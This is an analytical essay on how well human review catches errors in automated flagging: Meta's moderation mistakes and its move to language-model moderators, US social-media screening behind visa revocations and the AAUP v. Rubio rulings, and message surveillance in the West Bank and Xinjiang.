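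The user whose case reached the Board had lost the appeal. The reviewer dropped the claim about criminal organisations and removed the cartoon for inciting violence instead. Meta later said both reasons were wrong. The reviewer may have honestly misread a violent picture. But if she could see that the image was in a bank, she had a strong hint that it broke some rule, and she may have looked for one that fit.

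Meta restored the posts of users who hadn't appealed, and cancelled the strikes on their accounts, only after the Board had taken the case. The number of these users isn't public because Meta did not allow the Board to publish it. If one user in 20 appealed, the bank removed about 4,300 copies, and more than 4,000 people lost a post without appealing.

### Forty-five flags on one video

In May 2023 a small Pakistani news outlet posted a video of a politician's speech to parliament. He said the country would not heal until it hanged some of its public officials, and he counted himself among the guilty. According to the Oversight Board's *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024), Meta's software flagged the video 45 times between June and September. Moderators reviewed only two of these flags. In the first review they found nothing wrong, and in the second they decided the video broke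 the rule against inciting violence.

The video stayed up because the outlet belonged to Meta's cross-check programme, which gives posts by certain accounts an extra review before removal. Meta's experts then found no violation, and the Oversight Board agreed that the speech was figurative and that the outlet was reporting it as news. For most users, Meta removes a post as soon as a reviewer finds that it breaks the rules, according to the Board's review of cross-check. Meta would therefore probably have removed the same video if an ordinary user had posted it.

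Repeated flagging is dangerous for harmless posts because a rejected flag can come back, while a confirmed one ends the matter unless the author appeals. The chance that a harmless post survives n reviews is:

chance of survival = (1 − share of false flags that reviewers accept)ⁿ

If reviewers uphold only one false flag in ten, a harmless post has a 90% chance of staying up after one review and 81% after two. If reviewers had looked at all 45 flags, its chance would have been less than 1%.

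Meta's remedy is software that automatically closes further reports on a post once reviewers have cleared it a certain number of times. This protects posts like the Pakistani video, but it also preserves reviewers' mistakes. In a Serbian case, users reported a post 397 times, including 362 times for hate speech. The Oversight Board found that the software had rejected a later report without showing it to anybody because several reviewers had already cleared the post. The Board ruled that the post should have come down. In the Colombian case, the software repeated a wrong removal.

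### What an overturn rate measures

Reviewers were wrong in all these cases, but the cases don't show how often reviewers are wrong. The Board chooses cases that raise larger questions, and users bring it only disputes they have already lost. Dispute bodies in the EU also hear mainly from people who were unhappy with the platform's answer and persistent enough to challenge it further.

Ordinary appeals are a skewed sample too. Someone who knows her post was harmless is more likely to appeal than a spammer. In a made-up example, a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them by mistake. Half of the people whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, but only 5% of the others do.

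| | Reviewers who restore every mistaken removal | Reviewers who restore one in five |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken removals | 100 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 |
| Appeals by people wrongly affected | 50 | 50 |
| Other appeals | 45 | 45 |
| Successful appeals | 50 | 10 |
| Overturn rate | 53% | 11% |

The same software mistakes produce a high overturn rate when reviewers are careful and a low one when they defer to the software. A falling overturn rate may therefore mean that the software has improved, that reviewers have stopped checking, or that wronged users have stopped appealing.

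For public posts, Meta now has a better method than counting successful appeals. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes how the company samples content it has acted on and has people label it again, sometimes using two people and a third to settle disagreements. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives the resulting precision for that quarter as more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was a mistake.

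A one-in-ten error rate affects many posts. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* gives Meta's own counts for the quarter as more than 36.5 million mistakes on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, or more than 570,000 a day in total. Meta emphasizes that these are fewer than one in 1,000 of all posts, which is true but mostly reflects how few posts it removes.

Even a random sample can miss mistakes that reviewers share. Two reviewers agreed that the wampum belt post was hate speech, so people labelling the sample with the same guidance would probably have counted its removal as correct. An average can also hide a bad category, as the Board warned in that case. If precision is 95% for nine-tenths of removals but 55% for the other tenth, which might be posts that quote hatred to condemn it, overall precision is still 91%.

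### Fewer removals, fewer mistakes

In January 2025 Meta cut back its automated enforcement. It kept using software to search for severe violations, such as terrorism and child exploitation, but would mostly wait for users to report lesser ones. It also began using language models as a second check on some posts before acting.

Meta soon reported large improvements. Mistakes in the United States fell by roughly 50% between the last quarter of 2024 and the first of 2025, and by the second quarter Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the cut at more than 75%. The number of mistakes depends on two things, however:

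mistakes = removals × (1 − precision)

A company that removes half as many posts will make half as many mistakes, even if its decisions are no more accurate. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that spam removals fell by almost exactly half, from 730 million to 366 million, over the period of the first claim. The removal figures and the figure in Meta's claim may cover different regions, and Meta did not explain how it calculated the latter. Users benefited if fewer of them lost harmless posts, but the claims don't show that reviewers or software became better at telling harmless posts from harmful ones. Removing fewer posts also led to more violent content and harassment on Facebook.

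Precision is a better test of accuracy, and it has improved a little. At the end of the first half of 2026, it averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Facebook's precision had barely changed since the previous autumn, while Instagram's had risen by up to five points. Between those dates, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of wrongly removed posts, as Meta admits in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

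### Language models in place of reviewers

In 2025, Meta used language models to screen out posts that it was "highly confident" broke no rules, so that reviewers could concentrate on the rest, according to WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*. In March 2026, it announced a much larger shift to AI over the next few years.

By June 2026 language models were handling about half of the requests that once went to human reviewers, and Meta planned to raise that share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises a Financial Times report, also reports that Meta trained the models on reviewers' past decisions. The models may therefore have learned mistakes like the one about the wampum belt.

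Meta defends its use of AI models in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* by saying that it compares their decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and deploys a model only when it consistently beats the existing methods. On average, the company says, the new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. If people get 10 removals in 100 wrong, the models would get about 8.7 wrong. This is an improvement, especially as models don't tire or hurry at the end of a shift, but most of the mistakes would remain.

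The average also doesn't show which posts the models get wrong. Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, who chair the Oversight Board, welcomed the plan on its behalf in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. They saw possible benefits for languages that moderators have long neglected. But they asked Meta to publish its test results so that outsiders could see how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones.

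It has also become harder to tell who decides an appeal. Notebookcheck reports that Meta promised in March to keep people in the lead on the most critical decisions, such as appeals against account suspensions. The Next Web (2026) describes the same announcement as giving AI more power over appeals too, and says that Meta laid off thousands of staff a few months later, including people who did this work. It reports that a couple who run a business from Portugal lost their account over alleged fraud. Meta rejected their appeal after a week and told them they could not ask for another review. More than 60,000 users have signed a petition asking for humans to review appeals. In June the Oversight Board found a lack of transparency and consistency in how Meta disables accounts.

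Employees told the Guardian in November 2026 that some moderation teams had lost half their staff. They said the software misses nuance, especially outside English, and removes legitimate posts. In *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, Harrison Dupré (2026) quotes one as saying it was now much harder to reach anyone at Meta who could help with a difficult case. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. The monthly rate rose about sixfold, though the group may have become better known, and some takedowns may have been justified.

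Meta's figures and its employees' complaints can both be accurate. Precision counts posts, so wrongly disabled accounts don't lower it, and the latest figure is several months older than the complaints. A company can also make fewer mistakes overall while getting worse at correcting them, and the corrections may matter more to the person affected.

### The case for letting software act first

No platform could have people carefully review everything. During the Oversight Board's review of cross-check, Meta told the Board that it was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day. TipRanks' *Meta’s Oversight Board criticizes cross-check program* quotes the Board's conclusion that even 99% accuracy would mean a million mistakes a day. Moderators in India get 19 seconds per item under their quotas. At that rate, reviewing each attempt once would take about 75,000 people working seven hours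 a day. At three minutes per item, it would take more than 700,000.

Speed matters most when a post does harm while it awaits review. Meta's platforms sent over 2.6 million reports of child sexual exploitation to the American clearing house in the last quarter of 2025, and more than 2 million of them concerned shared photos and videos of abuse. Software that compares uploads with a bank of known images can block a copy before anybody sees it. If a reviewer had to confirm each match first, the image would stay in circulation in the meantime and the reviewer would have to look at it.

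Too little reviewing capacity also leaves harmful posts up. When the pandemic began in 2020, Meta started closing some reports automatically to reduce its reviewers' workload. Engadget's *Meta’s Oversight Board raises concerns over automated moderation of hate speech* describes a 2020 Instagram post that used a cartoon character to spread Holocaust denial. Users reported it six times, and four times the software either found no violation or closed the report. Better software could have caught the post without extra staff. There is some evidence that software now helps. In the first half of 2026, nudity and sexual content fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% of Facebook views, which Meta credits to language models.

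The Oversight Board accepts that automation is essential at this scale, but it objects to relying on software alone for the kinds of posts that software is known to misread. The Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* describes an Instagram post from Brazil that showed the symptoms of breast cancer. A classifier removed it as nudity, although the words "Breast Cancer" appeared at the top in Portuguese. After the Board's ruling, Meta updated its software to look for such signs. In 30 days in early 2023, the change helped send 2,500 more posts to human reviewers that the software would previously have removed by itself. At three minutes per post, one person could check a day's share of about 83 posts in a little over four hours.

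## Social media screening of visa holders and immigrants in the United States

American immigration agencies search social media posts to decide who may stay in the country. They began doing so in earnest after a terrorist attack in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015. Within two weeks, 25 senators asked the Department of Homeland Security to check the social media of visa applicants, and the department set up a task force and started trials.

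### Trials without a measure of success

US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) ran the first trials of social media screening. In December 2015 its officers began searching for applicants' accounts with an automated tool, and concluded that the applicants had little presence on the platforms the tool could search. In April 2016 they tried a tool from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on applicants who had volunteered their user names. The accounts it found did not always belong to the applicants, so officers had to check the results by hand, and USCIS decided that searching by hand worked better.

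Careful reading won't catch the error when a tool matches an applicant to someone else's social media account. If a tool matches 1,000 applicants to accounts and gets 50 wrong, officers will judge 50 people by strangers' posts. An officer could read the whole thread in her own language, with no label on the screen and no deadline, and correctly identify a threat, but still reach the wrong conclusion about the applicant because someone else wrote it.

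*DHS' Pilots for Social Media Screening Need Increased Rigor to Ensure Scalability* (2017), a report by the department's inspector general, found that USCIS had never defined success for its trials, for example by deciding what share of correct matches would be good enough. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began its own trial in August 2016 with applicants for temporary visas. It had chosen which figures to collect but had no plan for using them to judge the results. The department agreed to set better measures, and pointed out that when the task force began, neither the government nor private companies could screen social media on a large scale.

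One set of USCIS trials came closer to the flagging that platforms do. The trials compared manual searches with two commercial programs for screening people who had entered on fiancé visas and wanted permanent residence. One program gave scores that helped officers choose which cases to read, and the other filtered posts by location and keyword. USCIS (2020) included its reviews of the trials in 148 pages released after a public records request, but it blacked out parts of 140 pages, including nearly everything about how well the programs worked.

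According to the ACLU, a civil liberties group that obtained such documents, the trials flagged only a few posts, although USCIS described the threshold as low. The group takes this as a sign that the screening doesn't work. It could also mean that hardly any applicants had posted anything worrying. Without a measure of success, a trial can't show whether the tool missed worrying posts or there were few to find.

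### What officials said about "Catch and Revoke"

In March 2025, senior State Department officials told a reporter about an effort called "Catch and Revoke" to cancel the visas of foreigners who appeared to support Hamas or other designated terrorist groups. According to Axios' *State Dept. to use AI to revoke visas of foreign students*, it included AI-assisted reviews of the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders. Officials were looking for signs of sympathy with terrorism after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. They were also checking news reports of demonstrations and lawsuits brought by Jewish students, and planned to search internal databases for arrests.

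Screening people is harder on the innocent than screening messages, because each person has many posts and a single false flag is enough to bring them to an officer's attention:

chance of at least one false flag = 1 − (1 − false-flag rate)ⁿ

Suppose software reads 500 posts from each of 50,000 students and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless posts, the rate in the earlier example. About 39% of innocent students, or nearly 20,000 people, would have at least one post flagged. If the false-flag rate were a hundred times lower, about 250 would. The number of students human reviewers would have to clear therefore depends heavily on the software's error rate, but the officials' account in Axios includes no error rate or description of who would check the results.

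The name comes from a cable that Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, sent to more than 200 diplomatic posts on 28 February 2025. He told consular officers that they should generally revoke the visa of anyone they caught misusing it. The cable's full title refers to the "timely processing" of messages from visa systems, which suggests that it was partly meant to speed up action on alerts officers already received. In May the department told its posts that revocations in March and early April were 150% higher than in the same weeks of 2024. That figure does not show how many of the revocations were mistakes.

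In a cable of 25 March, Rubio widened the screening well beyond students. He required officers to check the social media of applicants for temporary and permanent visas, and of current visa holders.

### Contractors with half an hour

In October 2025, ICE acquired a $5.7 million monitoring system from Zignal Labs, whose platform processes over 8 billion posts a day in more than 100 languages, according to The Tech Buzz's *ICE launches AI-powered surveillance system to monitor millions online* (2025). Palantir, a data analysis company, won $30 million to build ImmigrationOS, a system meant to help ICE identify and arrest the people it most wants to remove and track who has left. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Palantir Awarded $30 Million to Build ImmigrationOS Surveillance Platform for ICE* gives September 2025 as the date for a prototype.

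In early October 2025, Wired reported that ICE also wanted people to search social media for leads around the clock. The plan comes from a request for information, which agencies publish to find out which contractors might be interested. NextShark's *ICE plans round-the-clock social media surveillance of immigrants, activists* describes teams of 12 contractors in Vermont and 16 in California. They would have 30 minutes to work on leads in urgent cases, such as somebody on ICE's ten most wanted list, and eight hours in low-priority cases. Engadget's *ICE is planning to create a surveillance team that hunts for leads* reports that low-priority cases include people with a significant arrest history but no convictions.

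The contractors' shortest deadline is half an hour, much longer than the 19 seconds a moderator in India gets, but their work is different. ScheerPost's *Always Watching* (2025), an article on the plan, describes contractors combining posts with files from commercial data brokers and government databases to produce a dossier for ICE's field offices. The easiest mistake in that job is to attach the wrong account or address to a name, as the DARPA tool did in 2016. The shortest deadline at least applies to cases where ICE presumably already knows the most about the person.

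The number of contractors also limits how much software output they could check. If all 28 worked seven hours a day and spent three minutes on each flag, they could handle about 3,900 flags a day. To stay within that limit, software reading 8 billion posts a day could flag no more than about one in two million. In practice, ICE would probably search for particular people or subjects, and it isn't clear that the contractors would work from Zignal's results.

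### From 5,000 names to five case files

Most of what the public knows about how people in this system make decisions comes from one lawsuit. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and the Middle East Studies Association (MESA) sued Rubio and other officials in March 2025, arguing that the government was deporting people for pro-Palestinian views. After a nine-day trial, Judge William Young (2025), in *Findings of Fact and Rulings of Law*, reconstructed how the government went from identifying people to arresting them.

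In early March 2025, leaders at Homeland Security told Peter Hatch to look at the protesters. Hatch ran the intelligence office of Homeland Security Investigations, the ICE branch that normally pursues criminal networks. His main source of names was Canary Mission, a website that listed more than 5,000 people it accused of promoting hatred of the United States, Israel and Jews. Hatch had not heard of the site before that month. Other names came from the pro-Israel group Betar, from senior officials and apparently from the office of Tom Homan, the White House "border czar".

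Hatch's usual analysts could not get through so many names, so he assembled people from counterterrorism, cyber intelligence and trade into a "tiger team", an internal term for a group that works fast. Nobody gave him a deadline, but he testified that he knew he could not take six months. The team wrote reports on 100 to 200 of the roughly 5,000 people.

These analysts did well by the measures used for flag reviewers. They forwarded 2 to 4% of the names, while Lawrence's school officials accepted over a third of their alerts. Hatch also read a larger share of the analysts' reports than usual. His office produces 25,000 to 30,000 reports a year, and he reads about 1,000 of them. He read about 100 of the reports on the protests, which was at least half.

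A low acceptance rate is reassuring only if the reviewers apply the right test. Hatch normally had his analysts write a report on everyone they looked at. This time, because of the volume, he understood that they should write one only on people who had taken part in protests. He also told the court that they looked for violence, obstruction and support for terrorist organisations, but nobody had defined such support. Since protesting was enough for a report, reading faster or slower would have made little difference.

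### What each person checked

After the analysts, a report went through several more people before anybody was arrested.

| Person | What they worked from | What they checked or decided |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts | Canary Mission and other lists, public posts, government records | Whether the person had protested, and any "indicators" of crime or support for terrorism |
| Peter Hatch, intelligence | About 100 of the reports | Read them, but did not sign them off |
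| Andre Watson, national security | The analysts' report | Signed a letter, which somebody else had written, referring the person to the State Department |
| John Armstrong, consular affairs | The letter and the report | Recommended deportation to Rubio, or revoked a visa himself |
| Marco Rubio | Armstrong's memo | Decided whether green card holders, and some visa holders, were deportable |
| Arresting agents | The State Department's decision | In two cases, asked whether the arrest had a legal basis |

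No one on this list clearly had the job of deciding whether a person had supported terrorism. Hatch testified that an analyst looks for indicators and does not judge whether the activity amounts to support. Watson, the official who later answered for the terminated student records, sent the analysts' findings on. A trial summary by the Knight First Amendment Institute, whose lawyers represented the professors, quotes him agreeing that he had referred every case for which he received such a report. He therefore referred any case for which he received an unfounded report, though he may not have received all of the 100 to 200. Armstrong relied only on the letters and reports for the cases he sent to Rubio.

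In the file on Badar Khan Suri, a Georgetown University researcher whose father-in-law was a senior Hamas figure, analysts wrote that, according to open sources, he spread Hamas propaganda. Those sources were a website called meforum.org, an Instagram post by somebody who claimed a connection with that website, articles Khan Suri had posted, and Instagram posts of his that "appear" to be pro-Palestinian. Watson wrote in his letter that Khan Suri was "actively supporting Hamas terrorism". Armstrong's department looked for independent information, found nothing more about antisemitic conduct or intimidation of Jewish students, and told Rubio so. Armstrong still recommended deportation, writing that his department deferred to ICE, and Rubio's own memo repeated the phrase. All the information the three officials had about Khan Suri's conduct when they signed came from one report.

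After the final sign-off, officials could also make claims that went beyond the files. The White House press secretary said that Mahmoud Khalil, a Columbia University protest leader, had handed out Hamas leaflets, but the files contained no evidence that he had.

The case of the Tufts University student Rümeysa Öztürk is the strongest evidence that better checking would not have been enough. She had co-written an article urging the university to sell investments linked to Israel. Analysts attached it to their report, together with a Canary Mission entry and news of a student group that Tufts had suspended. Stuart Wilson, a State Department official, read the file carefully and wrote in a memo to Armstrong that ICE had provided no evidence of antisemitic activity, public support for a terrorist organisation, or involvement in what got the group suspended. He nevertheless told Armstrong that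 Armstrong could revoke her visa at his discretion.

Armstrong did so the same day. He testified that he had "thought long and hard" about the case, and Young believed him. His notes included the words "actions, not words", meaning that he was relying on Öztürk's protests and associations, not her writing. Young concluded that Armstrong had misunderstood the law, because the First Amendment also protects protest and association. Four days later, plainclothes agents handcuffed Öztürk in the street. They moved her through two other states and flew her to Louisiana, and she could not speak to a lawyer for almost 24 hours.

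This independent check found the error but didn't stop it. Armstrong's memos to Rubio followed the same pattern. He warned that ICE had identified no other grounds for deporting Khalil and that courts might scrutinise the decision. For Khan Suri and for Mohsen Mahdawi, a Columbia student like Khalil, he added that a court might see their conduct as protected speech. The warnings were accurate, and judges soon intervened in all three cases. But Rubio could note the warnings and still sign, and he did so on the day he received each memo.

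Speed did play some part, as the dates show.

| 2025 | Analysts' report | Referral letter | State Department decision | Arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yunseo Chung | 6 March | 6 March | 8 March | None, as a court order prevented it |
| Mahmoud Khalil | 6 March | 7 March | 8 March | 8 March |
| Badar Khan Suri | 10 March | 14 March | 15 March | 17 March |
| Mohsen Mahdawi | 12 March | 14 March | 15 March | April |
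| Rümeysa Öztürk | 17 March | 21 March | 21 March | 25 March |

Officials who had only a day or two could not investigate much. A slower process might have spared Khan Suri if somebody had checked the sources behind the report on him. It would probably not have spared Öztürk, because the facts against her were correct and undisputed, and Armstrong thought they were sufficient. He also had no written definition of antisemitism to apply. The State Department has one on its website, which says that criticism of Israel similar to criticism of any other country is not antisemitic, but he told the court that there was a common understanding of the term. He thought that claiming to be against Israel but not against Jews was usually "a dodge". When asked, he said that calling for an arms embargo on Israel could count against a visa holder.

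These five cases may not be typical. They were prominent, and the professors' lawyers had good reason to show the judge the weakest files. By late March Rubio said he had revoked 300 visas or more, and the evidence in many of those cases may be stronger than in these five.

### Where the AI was

Axios reported AI-assisted reviews of tens of thousands of accounts, but Young's description of how officials chose these five people mentions no AI. People compiled the lists, analysts searched them, and other people wrote the letters. Like a classifier, the website produced a long list of suspects that somebody else had to check. Young made no finding on whether its entries were true.

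At least three explanations could reconcile the two accounts. The State Department may have used AI for some of the other 300 or so revocations. It may have run the reviews and got little from them, as USCIS apparently did in 2016. Or the officials may have described a plan as if it were already under way. The trial was about protesters whom Homeland Security referred, so it could not show what consular officers found on their own.

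The case is still useful evidence about human review of machine flags, although it is not an example of it. It shows what officials under pressure from above did with a list of accusations they had not compiled and had little reason to trust. An ICE agent who worked on Khalil's arrest had heard that Rubio or the White House had an interest in him. The same officials seem unlikely to have been more sceptical of a list from a computer.

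### The rulings and the appeal

On 30 September 2025 Young ruled that foreigners lawfully in the country have the same right to free speech as citizens. He also found that Rubio and Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, had deliberately tried to deter them from using it. He based this finding on clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than he needed to apply.

The effects had reached many people who had not been flagged. Bernhard Nickel, a German philosopher at Harvard with a green card, stopped signing public letters and cancelled trips to see his terminally ill brother. Megan Hyska, a Canadian professor at Northwestern, decided not to publish an article she had already written. Error rates count people who were wrongly flagged, but not those who may stay silent because an arrest looks like punishment for an opinion they share.

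On 22 January 2026, Young declared the policy unconstitutional and set it aside under the law that governs federal agencies, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's summary that day. He also ordered that if a member of either association challenged a change to their immigration status, courts should presume that the government was retaliating for their speech unless it proved otherwise by clear and convincing evidence. He called this presumption a sanction, and it would have required the government to show in each case that it had acted for a proper reason.

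Both sides appealed. An appeals court suspended the sanction while it considers the case, and the professors say that they never asked for the sanction and do not defend it. In AAUP's *Principal and Response Brief* (2026), filed in August, they instead ask for an injunction, which Young had declined to issue. They argue that the government still denies having such a policy while claiming the right to use the same powers. The government filed its *Government's Response and Reply* (2026) on 29 October. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*, the written arguments are complete and the court has not yet set a hearing date. Several large unions, including the United Auto Workers and the Communications Workers of America, have filed in support of the professors.

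In August 2026 a second judge, Noël Wise, reached a similar conclusion, ruling in favour of Stanford University's student newspaper, which had told the court that some international students were afraid to speak out. Spitalniak (2026), in *Judge rules Trump policies deporting foreign students based on speech unconstitutional*, quotes her as saying that freedom of speech "is not the government's to take".

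### The government's case

The government's best argument is that nobody has a right to a visa. Officials refuse visas every day without having to explain why, and Rubio's test for revoking one was whether he would have granted it if he had known what he knew now. To deport a green card holder for lawful speech on foreign policy grounds, the secretary of state must personally decide that a compelling interest is at stake. Revoking a visa doesn't require this, so Armstrong could decide Öztürk's case alone. The Harvard Crimson reported that government lawyers argued in an early filing that the First Amendment applies to foreigners, but not in full.

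Safety is the other main argument. Armstrong told the court that a mistake in this work could mean another Boston Marathon bombing or another 11 September. An official who thinks this way will accept a great many wrong revocations to avoid one attack. But Wilson had found nothing in Öztürk's file to connect her with violence, so revoking her visa had no identifiable safety benefit. The State Department official who spoke to Axios made a more modest case for AI, saying that it would be negligent to ignore public information when tools exist to read it. That is a reasonable argument for searching posts, but it leaves open what officers should do with a post once they have found it.

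At trial the government also denied that it had any policy of deporting people for their views. Libertarian Guide's *Defending Its Speech-Based Deportation Policy* reports that one of the government's lawyers compared the professors to Don Quixote. Young found that the policy did exist. But if the government were right, it would be admitting that its officers had no common rule for judging posts, so nobody, including the officers, could say which of their decisions were mistakes.

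### The error rates nobody can see

The figures needed to judge this screening are mostly missing, even for the oldest trials. The inspector general's published report leaves the numbers of confirmed accounts blank. For Catch and Revoke, officials told Axios that they had searched 100,000 student records for past revocations, but they didn't say how many posts the software had flagged or how many of those flags a person had rejected. The revocation figures don't separate people whom officers caught through social media from people with arrests or expired papers.

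Independent reviewers could in principle estimate one error rate from the trial. The analysts set aside more than 4,800 of the 5,000 names, and the reviewers could re-read a sample of those files and a sample of the rest. They would first need a definition of support for terrorism. The White House's instructions to the agencies on what to look for are also unavailable. Officials from several departments held between 12 and 20 meetings on visas and related matters, mostly in March 2025. Some were with Stephen Miller, the deputy chief of staff, and the government claimed privilege over what he said.

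The Knight Institute is suing for records about a related decision by the White House office that reviews regulations. The office had rejected a rule requiring people to disclose their social media accounts to the government, but later approved a nearly identical one.

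## Human review as a justification for surveillance and arrests

Stuart Wilson, the State Department official who read Rümeysa Öztürk's file, found no evidence for the accusations against her, but agents arrested her anyway. A review like his still helps the institution that orders it, because officials can say afterwards that somebody examined the case.

*Nominal review* is a human approval step that exists on paper but rarely or never changes the outcome. Wilson did his part properly, so the term describes the process around him better than his own work. Outsiders have difficulty judging how careful a reviewer is, because a careful reviewer may be ignored and a careless one thanked.

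### What an institution gains from a check that corrects nothing

Some laws put stricter conditions on decisions that a machine makes alone, so a company or agency may avoid those conditions by having a person sign off on the decision.

Human review also gives officials an answer to critics. The Israeli army, for example, says that professionals handle its translated intercepts rigorously, but outsiders can't test this claim without an error rate. Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that keeping a human in the loop is becoming the default safeguard for government AI in the United States, from the White House's policy framework to state bills. He calls the logic "intuitive and politically reassuring".

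Human approval can also allow surveillance to expand. A reviewer who spends three minutes on each flag gets through 140 in seven working hours, but at 20 seconds each she gets through 1,260. Her employer can then scan nine times as many people with the same staff and still truthfully say that a person approved every case.

If a flag turns out to be wrong, the record will normally show who confirmed it, but is much less likely to show who set the threshold or decided that 20 seconds was enough to review a message.

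This can happen without anyone planning it. A manager can add a review step in good faith, then cut the time per flag each time the queue grows, until reviewers correct almost nothing but everyone still relies on the step.

### Texts rated for danger in the West Bank

In 2015, Palestinians, many of them teenagers unknown to the security services, carried out a wave of stabbings and car attacks on Israelis. Yossi Sariel, then an intelligence officer in the army command responsible for the West Bank, later wrote that traditional intelligence agencies were helpless because some attackers did not know even a day earlier what they would do. According to an officer who served under him, his answer was to track everyone all the time.

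+972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* and the Guardian's *‘A million calls an hour’*, both from a joint investigation, describe a system from this period nicknamed "noisy message". It scanned text messages between Palestinians in the West Bank and rated each for danger based on whether it contained suspicious words. It could identify people who wrote about weapons or about wanting to die. The Guardian's sources said in August 2025 that it was still in use.

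The army has published no error rate for it. But suppose two million people each send five texts a day, for the same total of 10 million messages as in the earlier hypothetical system. If software wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless texts, about 84% of harmless writers would have at least one text flagged within a year. This is roughly consistent with what an intelligence officer who had recently served in the West Bank told +972 Magazine, that almost nobody there is "clean" based on what intelligence has on them.

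When the army needed to arrest someone and didn't have a good enough reason, the same officer said, it would "find the excuse" in the stored data. He was talking about a larger archive, the recordings of millions of phone calls that Unit 8200 had kept on Microsoft's servers since 2022. An analyst who searches the archive for an excuse may read whole conversations carefully, but he can't clear anybody, because he is looking only for something that supports an arrest and can stop when he finds it.

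Commanders may also decide in advance how many people to arrest. They choose suspects from lists that keep growing in every Palestinian town, and one source told +972 Magazine that sometimes a division commander simply wants 100 arrests a month in his area. With such a target, careful selection can't prevent mistakes:

wrong arrests ≥ arrests wanted − real threats on the list

If 20 people on the list are planning attacks, at least 80 of the 100 arrests will be of people who are not. The sources thought the accuracy of the language models was a less pressing problem in the West Bank than the number of arrests the models made possible.

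Several of them said that a vague or general suspicion is often enough for administrative detention. The army holds these detainees without charge or trial for renewable six-month periods, on evidence it doesn't disclose. An army commander signs the order and a military judge reviews it, so at least two people approve each detention. But a detainee who can't see the evidence can't tell the judge that the message was a joke or was mistranslated.

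About 1,300 people were in administrative detention in the month before October 2023, according to New Lines Magazine's *The Curious Gaps in the Israeli Army’s Updates*. By February 2026, 3,358 Palestinians were held this way, DW reported, citing the Israeli rights group HaMoked. WAFA, the Palestinian news agency, put the total at more than 3,532 by early April. These counts don't show how many cases began with an intercepted message.

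Other officers defended the surveillance. Several insisted that the call archive had prevented attacks and saved Israeli lives, and one said it was reassuring to hear somebody say "I want to become a martyr" and know that the system had picked it up. An archive of this size very likely helped to stop at least one attack, although neither article describes a particular one, and it did not prevent the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Even if the archive saved lives, it could also have supplied excuses. The army's spokesperson said the army operates in accordance with international law and aims to counter terrorism.

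All of this testimony is anonymous. The investigation drew on 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, but the most damaging remarks, about the excuse and the 100 arrests, each come from one person. Leaked Microsoft documents support the account of the archive but do not show how officers used it. After publication, the army said Microsoft had not worked with it on storing or processing data. Microsoft then told Israeli officials that it had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, according to Lawfare. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) told employees that the company had disabled some services to a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. The sources were therefore right about at least part of what outsiders have been able to check. More than a decade ago, reservists from Unit 8200 signed a letter refusing to serve, which made related complaints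 about the use of surveillance. They did not publish their names either, and the army dismissed the letter as a fringe group's publicity stunt, according to IBTimes UK.

Israeli officials have spoken more openly about arrests for public posts. In October 2026 Israel's Channel 12 reported on an army unit, set up after 7 October 2023, that watches Palestinians' social media and passes what it finds to forces on the ground. According to *The occupation turns Palestinians' posts into a pretext for arrest and pursuit in the West Bank* (2026), an Arabic summary of the report by the partisan Palestinian Information Center, the army had arrested more than 600 people it considered leading inciters and sent them for trial, 215 of them since the start of 2026. One official said soldiers making an arrest for another reason, such as a search for weapons, may also find flags or other signs that the army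 treats as incitement. The summary doesn't mention software, so people may have found all of these posts by hand.

### 24,412 names in one week in Xinjiang

There is testimony about the West Bank but hardly any figures. A leaked document gives figures for a single week in Xinjiang, the region of western China where the authorities have interned very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims.

Police in Xinjiang used a database called the Integrated Joint Operation Platform, which sent local officials the names of people it rated suspicious. The alerts drew on many kinds of data and were about people, not single messages. A party security command reported the results in secret bulletins, some of which journalists published in 2019. Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017) covers four prefectures in southern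 Xinjiang from 19 to 25 June 2017, when the platform flagged 24,412 people.

| Outcome by 25 June | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training", the official name for the camps | 15,683 | 64% |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 23% |
| Preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Criminal detention | 706 | 3% |
| No outcome given | 419 | 2% |

The command listed no category for people whom officials had cleared. The 419 in the last row is the difference between the total and the listed outcomes. Part of that difference may come from copying or translation errors, since the totals for the four prefectures add up to 200 more than the total given. Even if officials had cleared all 419 people, they would have accepted about 98% of the flags they had settled. On the generous assumption that half of the flags were right, officials would still have accepted at least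 95% of the wrong ones.

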